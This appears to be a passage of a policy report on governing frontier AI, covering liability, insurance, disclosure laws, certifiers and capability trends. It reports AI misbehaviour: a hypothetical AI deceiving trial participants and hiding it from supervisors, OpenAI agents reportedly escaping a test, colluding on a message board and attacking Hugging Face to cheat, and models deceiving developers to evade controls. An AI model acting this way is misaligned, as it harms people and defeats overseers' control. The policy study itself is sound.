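The insurance market is far from ready for this. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25–50 million per customer, so a developer would need 20,000 of the largest ones to cover $1 trillion. Requiring that much insurance by law would in effect ban the model, while requiring $300 million would barely change the $10 billion firm's incentives,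 since the firm and its insurer together would expect to pay $103 million instead of $100 million.

Insurers have good reasons not to cover AI risks. They can't see which models a customer uses or whether its safety measures exist, and they have few past losses to base prices on. A fault in one widely used model could also bring claims from thousands of customers at once, while insurance depends on most customers not having accidents at the same time. CSIS suggests that government-licensed verification organisations could give insurers the information they lack. That would probably help, but it would mean building much of a licensing system to make liability work.

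CSIS also recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear power companies to buy insurance and limits their liability beyond it. Weil objects that such a limit would free AI companies from paying for the disasters that liability is supposed to deter. A backstop makes it more likely that victims will get compensation and that businesses will use AI, but it gives developers no extra reason to prevent a catastrophe.

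Insurance doesn't remove the need for liability either. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause, because a company that can't lose in court has little to insure against. However, Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability would make companies buy cover for injuries that people have already insured themselves against. If companies pass on that cost, the rule could leave the people it protects worse off unless it makes AI considerably safer.

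### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's other reply is to collect damages before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, a court would add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying a system this untrustworthy carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

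The jury would have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. Weil replies that a regulator deciding how strict to be has to make the same kind of estimate before anyone has seen how the system fails. This is a good reply, but the legal obstacles are harder to answer. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil's award is 200 times the ordinary damages. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional.

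An award of $2 billion makes the developer bear the full expected cost of a catastrophe only if a near miss is certain to happen and reach court. If the chance of that is 10%, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk whose expected cost to others is $2 billion. A court could correct this by multiplying the award by ten, but a firm worth $10 billion couldn't pay $20 billion. The rarer near misses are, the larger the award has to be, until the developer is judgment-proof again. Weil accepts that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely, though he doesn't think there are strong reasons to expect that.

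Both replies are most useful for accidents that cost millions or a few billion dollars, which developers can pay for and insurers might learn to cover. For a trillion-dollar disaster, they depend on insurance that nobody sells or on smaller accidents happening first. Weil himself would supplement liability with other measures, possibly including direct regulation of open-weight models. Van der Merwe and colleagues give liability a smaller role, filling gaps until there is proper regulation and supporting that regulation afterwards.

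### What California and New York require

Victims need to know that a model was involved before they can sue over it, and legislatures need to know about a danger before they can write good rules for it. Disclosure laws are meant to supply this information. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

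Both laws cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model when they release it and report serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks, protect their model weights, and manage models used only inside the company. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

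Both laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks, but neither sets a level of safety that models must meet. This lets companies update their methods as the science improves, but a company that makes vague promises is less likely to break them.

The text of the amended RAISE Act from the New York State Senate is stricter than SB 53 in several ways:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
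|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
| Deadline if someone could soon die or be seriously injured | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who receives reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
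| Registration | None | Large developers must file details of their ownership and contacts every two years |

New York bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a registration. This resembles a licence, but the developer only has to supply the information and pay its share of the office's costs, and doesn't have to show that the model is safe.

In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only against large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces none of those penalties if it fails to. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The threat of bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent, but incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and California will publish only anonymized summaries,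 starting in January 2027.

Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The law also requires independent audits of large developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains.

### The first test of SB 53

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Fortune reported that they were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

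This seems like exactly the sort of event that a disclosure law should bring to light. But at a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The reason is in the definition. A "critical safety incident" has to be one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of or changes to them, that causes death or injury
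- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt. The last category doesn't require harm, so a lawyer could argue that it applied, depending on how the agents got out. The Institute for Law & AI calls the answer "far from clear" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

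The public learned the details anyway, from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. This is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works, since the next company might not disclose. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that OpenAI had asked the state to toughen a law the company had originally opposed.

A second case came in September, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the allegation is correct, this is how California's law is supposed to work. A company publishes its commitments, outsiders compare them with what it does, and the attorney general can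 sue if they don't match.

California has started to go beyond disclosure. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down their models. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, still thinks the veto was a mistake, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the bill. In November his office released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

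Supporters of disclosure can reasonably present this as a success. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to manage risks, checks what they say, and uses what it learns to write better rules. On this view, SB 53 was always meant to be followed by other laws. But most of the evidence that prompted California to act in 2026 came from outside the law's reporting system. The paper itself calls for the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

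The obvious fix is to require companies to report near misses. A federal discussion draft from the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would cover incidents that caused no harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, although it leaves out models that deceive their developers. CSIS recommends a national database modelled on the one for aviation, which lets pilots report mistakes confidentially and with some protection from punishment. Such reporting would be difficult to combine with Weil's proposal, because companies would have a strong reason not to report near misses if courts awarded billions of dollars for them. A government that wanted both would have to make reporting compulsory, punish concealment heavily, and decide whether victims could use the reports in court.

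### Building defences instead of restricting access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for resilience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it will change the world only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it, which is much slower than the pace of research. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

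Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from the development of useful products, and both from *diffusion*, the spread of those products through the economy. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. If they are right, a more capable model doesn't immediately cause more harm, and courts and regulators have time to notice problems while they are still small.

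Their argument for defences starts from the limited information a model has about how its output will be used. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. An email provider has better evidence, because it can see that the same message has gone to thousands of strangers from a new address. Its filter also works whichever model wrote the message, including a foreign one or a downloaded copy without safeguards. Software companies can also use AI to find flaws in their products before attackers do.

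Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They think nonproliferation would concentrate power in a few companies and governments and make everyone else depend on a few models, so a single fault could affect them all. They also consider it fragile, because the restrictions would fail once a dangerous model leaked or training became cheap enough, and a society that had relied on them would have neglected its defences. The falling cost of training and the short lag between leading closed models and open-weight ones support the argument that restrictions would fail.

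The best objection is that defences spread slowly too. A hospital that takes years to adopt an AI tool may take just as long to replace its insecure computers, while a criminal can download a new model in an afternoon. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox depended on such a delay, because the fixes hadn't yet reached users. For biological weapons the delay could be worse, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes many months. Most of the people who pay for defences also don't profit from AI, so without some form of liability, developers would impose costs on everyone else.

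Slow adoption by customers also offers no protection against a model that its own developer can't contain. OpenAI's models caused the attack on Hugging Face during an internal test, before they had begun to spread through the wider economy.

These objections don't show that restricting access is better, because people will need the defences anyway if the public can download most capabilities within months. The objections do suggest a more limited use for restrictions, which is to gain time. A cap that delayed a dangerous capability by a year would be much more useful if software companies and hospitals used the year to prepare.

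### Whether one country can hold back the frontier

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former US energy official, reaches similar conclusions by considering international politics. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but argues that no country alone can constrain the development of more capable models, for three reasons.

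Koonin's first argument is about verification. Inspectors can find nuclear programmes because enriching uranium takes large plants and rare materials. AI models are files that anyone can copy in seconds, researchers publish the methods, and a data centre training a model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Countries also have strong reasons to cheat, since AI brings military and economic power. Koonin compares this with climate agreements, under which countries have repeatedly missed or abandoned their targets. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI also has benefits that many voters want. A government that kept limiting AI would face opposition from cancer doctors and farmers, and Koonin doubts the government could hold out.

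Koonin concludes that rules which slow Western companies without slowing others would be "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He wants the United States to stay at the frontier, protect its infrastructure against AI attacks and fund research into how models work. He also favours narrow international agreements, such as one on AI that designs biological weapons. Companies would have to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and show them confidentially to a government body, though he warns that such paperwork can turn into "compliance theater". The body could require changes before a problem became a crisis, much as a bank examiner can, so even his programme is not purely after the fact.

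Koonin's point about verification is much weaker for the most capable models than for those that follow. His example of training that nobody could distinguish from weather forecasting is a model with 70 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 150 times as large. Governments could probably detect training on that scale, at least until better algorithms let developers train such models on smaller clusters.

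His argument about self-interest is harder to answer, because the short American lead over Chinese developers might not last through a long pause. But it matters less for rules with a narrower purpose, because a country doesn't need to control the global frontier to stop its own companies from losing control of their models. California, for example, could have required OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, to contain its agents better regardless of what developers in China were doing.

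## The case for governing companies, deployment and agents as well as models

A rule on how OpenAI must contain its agents would apply to the company's daily work, whereas a release licence governs one decision and a lawsuit follows one accident. Some researchers want many more such rules because what people can do with a model keeps changing after its release. They think a single test before release soon goes out of date, and that penalties after harm can't make up for that.

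Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) make the fullest version of this argument in *Position*. Nine of the 11 authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They use the term *model-level governance* for measures that depend on what a model can do, such as testing it for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards. They would keep these measures, but expect them to work less well as more capability comes from non-model gains (improvements that don't come from a better underlying model). Google has an interest in this debate because some of the new duties would fall on other companies, though its own large cloud business would face new duties too.

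### How people make a finished model more capable

*Inference gain* is the improvement a model gets from computing for longer, for example by making many attempts and combining the best parts. One such method let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models are now old, but the result shows how extra computing can narrow the gap between a leading company's model and one that anyone can download.

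*Systems gain* comes from the tools and software around a model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger (a tool for examining a program as it runs). Big Sleep became the first agent built on a language model to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the program's makers. People outside the model's developer can build such systems too. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex one around Anthropic's Claude Code and used it for spying. Once a design like this becomes public, anyone can copy it.

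*Asset gain* comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. For example, a government that keeps a list of undisclosed software flaws could give it to a model. Goemans and colleagues admit that secrecy makes these gains hard to measure. They cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute.

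A mistake that produces a wrong sentence in a chatbot could injure someone if the same model controlled a robot. A model that kept learning from its users could lose some of its safety training. Large numbers of agents trading in one market could set off a crash that no test of a single agent would have revealed.

### Why a single check goes out of date

Suppose a model breaks into a bank's computers in 1% of its attempts. A licensing agency can afford ten attempts, so it has about a 90% chance of seeing none succeed. It sees none and approves the model. An attacker then pays for 500 attempts, and the chance that at least one works is over 99%. If the price of running the model later falls to a tenth, someone with the agency's original budget can make 100 attempts and has a 63% chance of getting in. The risk changes even though the model's weights stay the same. The calculation assumes that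 attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell when one has worked, which is usually easy with a break-in.

The agency could test models more thoroughly, but it can't test them with tools that nobody has invented yet. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers estimate what someone with a given amount of money and time could get out of a model, instead of looking for the limit of what it can do. This is more manageable, but the estimate needs regular updating because the same money buys more computing each year. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to watch for new techniques, retest models already in use and forecast further gains. Forecasts look most promising for inference gain, where researchers have found fairly regular relationships between compute and performance. They are least useful for secret assets, whose effect is hard to estimate even now.

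Results also depend on where people use a system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After a poor start, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The paper argues that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes a system's risks will stay fairly stable after it goes on sale, which is a poor assumption for agents.

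In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude that an approval should cover only the version, tools and use that someone has checked, and that checks should continue after release. A licensing law could follow this advice by making licences expire. Requiring developers to reapply after changing a model wouldn't be enough, because a model may become more capable through software that someone else built. Expiry wouldn't help with open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

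One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and similar systems used models at or near the frontier, so a regulator that controlled the best models would control much of the danger. Goemans and colleagues reply that improvements outside the model also make weaker models more capable. More people could then do something dangerous, even if the most dangerous things still required the best model.

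*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) provides some newer evidence for the objection. It examined agents that do machine-learning engineering and found that adding hand-designed structure, such as separate planners and workers, helped strong agents little and often made their results worse. The paper's hypothesis is that developers now train models to do what the extra software used to do. This result conflicts with Goemans and colleagues' expectation that complex systems can add more as models improve. If the finding holds for other work, tests before release will capture more of what the best models can do. It has less bearing on secret data, or on an attacker who makes more attempts.

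### Companies that build on models

Goemans and colleagues would add four layers of governance to the rules for models. *System governance* applies to companies that build products on other companies' models. Most of these products, such as language-learning apps, don't add dangerous capabilities and need no special rules. But a company that builds a coding assistant far more capable than the model inside it should test the assistant and add safeguards, much as model developers do now. The model's developer would help by explaining what its own tests covered. It would be hard to identify the few companies whose products do add dangerous capabilities, because so many companies build on these models.

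### Companies that train models

*Entity governance* regulates the whole organisation that develops or provides frontier AI. It might require the organisation to have a safety committee, a channel for staff to report problems, and a policy of reviewing a model again before letting it reason for longer. Stricter versions would require the organisation to register or get authorisation to operate.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the most detailed argument for regulating companies. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who later joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. They prefer this to a compute threshold partly because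 of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than the usual threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Supporters of regulating AI companies compare them with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. Frontier AI is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on what the company keeps doing. Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or a company might own one model that is a skilled agent and a weaker one that knows how to make pathogens. Each model could be fairly safe alone, but the two might not be safe together.

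Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and separately before any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk. They take no position on how strict the rules should be, which could range from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

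A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be obvious in such a small industry, and courts already know how to treat related companies as one. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. This gap is serious because training costs are falling, and a company that copies last year's best model may spend far less than $1 billion. Goemans and colleagues concede the same weakness for open-weight models. They also warn that authorisation could favour established companies, and that internal safety rules can become a box-ticking exercise.

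### Agents and cloud providers

*Agent governance* limits what people may delegate to AI agents and how agents may deal with one another. The companies that build and run agents would restrict which files and accounts an agent can reach, give each agent an identifier so that others can trace its actions, and use common rules for communication between agents. An identifier would help people decide who is responsible for an agent's mistake. But agents can also fail as a group, by colluding or misunderstanding each other, as when OpenAI's agents used a shared message board during the attack on Hugging Face. Tests of a single model can't reveal these failures, and Goemans and colleagues say that researchers first need better tests of groups of agents.

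*Cloud governance* would make the companies that rent out computing power watch for misuse. They could check who their customers are and use software that saves a customer's records only when it detects activity such as work on a pathogen. They could also look for unusual bursts of computing, such as a customer running a model for days to search for software flaws. Goemans and colleagues think these signals would work best together. A suspicious request and a burst of computing from an unverified customer might justify a closer look, while the same pattern from a known security firm might not.

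This layer has the most serious obstacles. Privacy laws and contracts may forbid the monitoring, cloud companies would have to coordinate, and nobody knows whether dangerous uses will need enough computing to stand out. The cloud company might also be dishonest, and *Beyond Training* considers the case where whoever runs a model lies about which model it is.

Since all these layers can fail, Goemans and colleagues also want governments to invest in *societal resilience*. One of their examples is a US policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy made-to-order DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. This makes it harder for someone who has used AI to design a virus to obtain the DNA for it. The paper doesn't discuss how slowly defences can spread.

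Critics could say that this is premature, and that governments would spread their limited staff across a patchwork of weak rules. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of their proposals may prove unworkable, but reply that governments that wait until model-level governance has clearly failed will have nothing ready to replace it. That is a good reason to study the other layers now, and the paper mainly asks for research, monitoring and better forecasts. It helps a legislature much less in deciding which rules to pass this year.

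### Combining early and late controls

Suppose a developer tests a model, finds it safe enough and releases it. Three months later, someone publishes software that makes the model much better at hacking. The developer notices, retests the model with the new software and restricts access to the model. A cloud company spots a customer using an older copy to search for flaws, while banks hurry to repair their systems. If an attack succeeds anyway, the victims can sue.

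This position takes the test before release, the limits on what agents can reach and any requirement for companies to get authorisation from the case for structural controls. It takes monitoring, lawsuits and stronger defences from the case for after-the-fact oversight. It adds action between release and harm, when people have evidence of a new danger but nobody has been hurt. Such action depends heavily on somebody noticing that evidence and on the developer still being able to restrict the model.

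### Private bodies that certify developers

Neither of these papers settles who should do the checking. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private organisations do it under government supervision. Ball takes the idea from work on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

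A government commission would license several private certifiers with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose a certifier, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, it would be immune from tort claims over harm from other people's misuse of its models. A developer that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose this protection. The protection also wouldn't cover harm from a model that escaped during the developer's own use, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI.

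Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with the telephone. If someone uses a phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He thinks AI will become just as basic to the economy, and that no company could pay for all the harm people do with it. A critic could reply that AI, unlike a phone, can plan the fraud.

Ball gives several reasons for not leaving certification to one government regulator. Lawyers, doctors and other professions threatened by AI would all lobby it, perhaps for rules that require a licensed human to review the AI's work. He expects regulators to need AI themselves, but government agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Congress may also underfund the agency, as happened to the office that enforces chip export controls despite support from both parties. Developers need to share safety information without breaking antitrust law, and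 they may be more willing to trust a private body with it than an agency that could use it against them. Ball doesn't count recruitment as a problem specific to government, because the British and American AI safety institutes had hired able experts.

These reasons are weaker than they look, because Ball's scheme needs a competent commission to judge the certifiers. Lobbyists could pressure that commission too, and Congress could underfund it. But it would have a much narrower job and no broad power to write rules.

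### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

A certifier that developers choose has a reason to please them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed. Ball calls this danger a "race to the bottom". Under his proposal, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. A careful developer would then avoid a lax certifier, because another client's accident could leave the developer open to lawsuits.

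Whether this works depends on how likely developers think revocation is. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $500 million. The lenient certifier is the cheaper choice as long as the developer puts the yearly chance of revocation below 4%. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence because, with only a handful of leading developers, much of the industry could lose protection at once. Kalkar and colleagues would address the incentive more directly by paying evaluators from a common fund. If the fund's administrator also chose the evaluator, certifiers would have no reason to attract clients by being lenient, but Ball's scheme would lose the competition he values.

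### What the states adopted

An early version of a California bill, SB 813, was close to Ball's plan. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In its analysis, the state Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield" and noted that the organisation sponsoring the bill, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal. Both the state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of consumer lawyers opposed the bill.

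Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to return with a different kind of legal protection, but the summary of the final law in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes none. California will designate verification organisations, but developers don't have to use them and have little legal reason to. Connecticut began a voluntary pilot with up to five organisations. According to Kalkar and colleagues, verified companies there can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. CBIA, the state's main business association, objects in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that this isn't a true safe harbour and could lead to compulsory verification.

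Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo annual audits starting in 2028. Auditors must get access to all the material they need, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Because the audits are annual, they could miss months of capability gains that come from outside the model. The verification bodies in the FRONTIER Act would return every six months.

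## How fast capability, compute and use are growing, and what the forecasts say

Whether audits every six or twelve months are frequent enough depends on how much AI changes between them. Supporters of structural controls point out that models improve quickly on tests. Supporters of after-the-fact oversight reply that the same models have so far changed the economy slowly. Both sides' figures are correct but measure different things.

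### Computing power

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. At that rate, capacity would be six times as large in 18 months. The compute used to train notable models is growing a little faster, at about 4.3-fold a year.

Estimates of total capacity rely heavily on chip sales, so they measure how many chips exist better than how those chips are used. Companies divide their chips between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. A sixfold increase in capacity could produce a more capable model or let six times as many people use an existing one. A regulator can use these figures as an early warning of bigger models, but someone still has to find out what those models can do.

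### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of capability. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The curve can take this form:

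P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is 27 hours and b is 1 (a value chosen for illustration), the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs the 99% horizon more than the 50% one, but METR doesn't report it because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

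The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes people, and models usually finish a task several times faster. The people METR hires are new to each project, so its two-hour tasks are closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who already knows the code.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years, and that the best model's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models had by then reached horizons of up to 27 hours, or a little over three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

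Capabilities may be growing at different speeds in different fields. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute treats eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so growth may have been faster.

### How far to trust the trend

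The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Such an error would barely affect the growth rate, because it would shift the horizons of old and new models alike. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the growth rate.

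Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent growth more impressive than the earlier growth. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do. A model with twice the horizon can do longer tasks, but we can't conclude that it is twice as capable or twice as dangerous.

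Measurement is also getting harder as models improve. METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on its old tasks, so it needed longer ones. Having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long ones. The revision alone changed the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Over 18 months, doubling every 109 days gives a 33-fold increase, while doubling every 89 days gives a 71-fold increase.

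Tasks without a definite right answer are even harder to test than long tasks with one, which are already expensive to test. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. A regulator that relied on such tests would know most about the abilities developers can most easily improve, and much less about whether a model exercises good judgement.

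### A rule that takes 18 months to apply

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would span five doublings, or a 32-fold increase, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into 864 hours. That is about five months of full-time work. The result depends heavily on what happens to the doubling time:

| Assumption | Doublings in 18 months | Increase | 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
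| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 6.6 | 96-fold | About 2,600 hours |
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 5 | 32-fold | 864 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before | 4.3 | 19-fold | About 515 hours |
| The pace returns to one doubling every seven months | 2.6 | 6-fold | About 160 hours |

Progress could slow if developers ran short of money, electricity or suitable training tasks, or speed up if AI did more of the research. The extrapolation could also fail even if the pace holds, because work that takes a person five months usually involves other people and changing goals, and METR's tasks mostly don't. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

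Even in the slowest case, the models in use when the rule took effect could do tasks that take a person a month, compared with about three days when it passed. A statute that listed the safeguards a model needs might be obsolete by then. One that told a regulator to set and update the safeguards would last longer, as would one that made developers pay for any harm their models cause. Courts have a similar problem, since an 18-month lawsuit produces a ruling on a model five doublings out of date. So the calculation is a strong argument for short delays and flexible rules, but a much weaker one for choosing licences over lawsuits.

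### Faster research at Anthropic

The top row of the table would become more likely if AI were already speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether this was happening. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

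METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, the scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

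These figures are less certain than the confidence interval implies. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

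A rival explanation is that progress jumped once, when Anthropic developed Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this a reasonable reading of the public models but thinks the results for unreleased models rule it out. Lawmakers could adjust to a single jump by updating their rules once, but if progress kept accelerating, each update would go out of date faster than the last.

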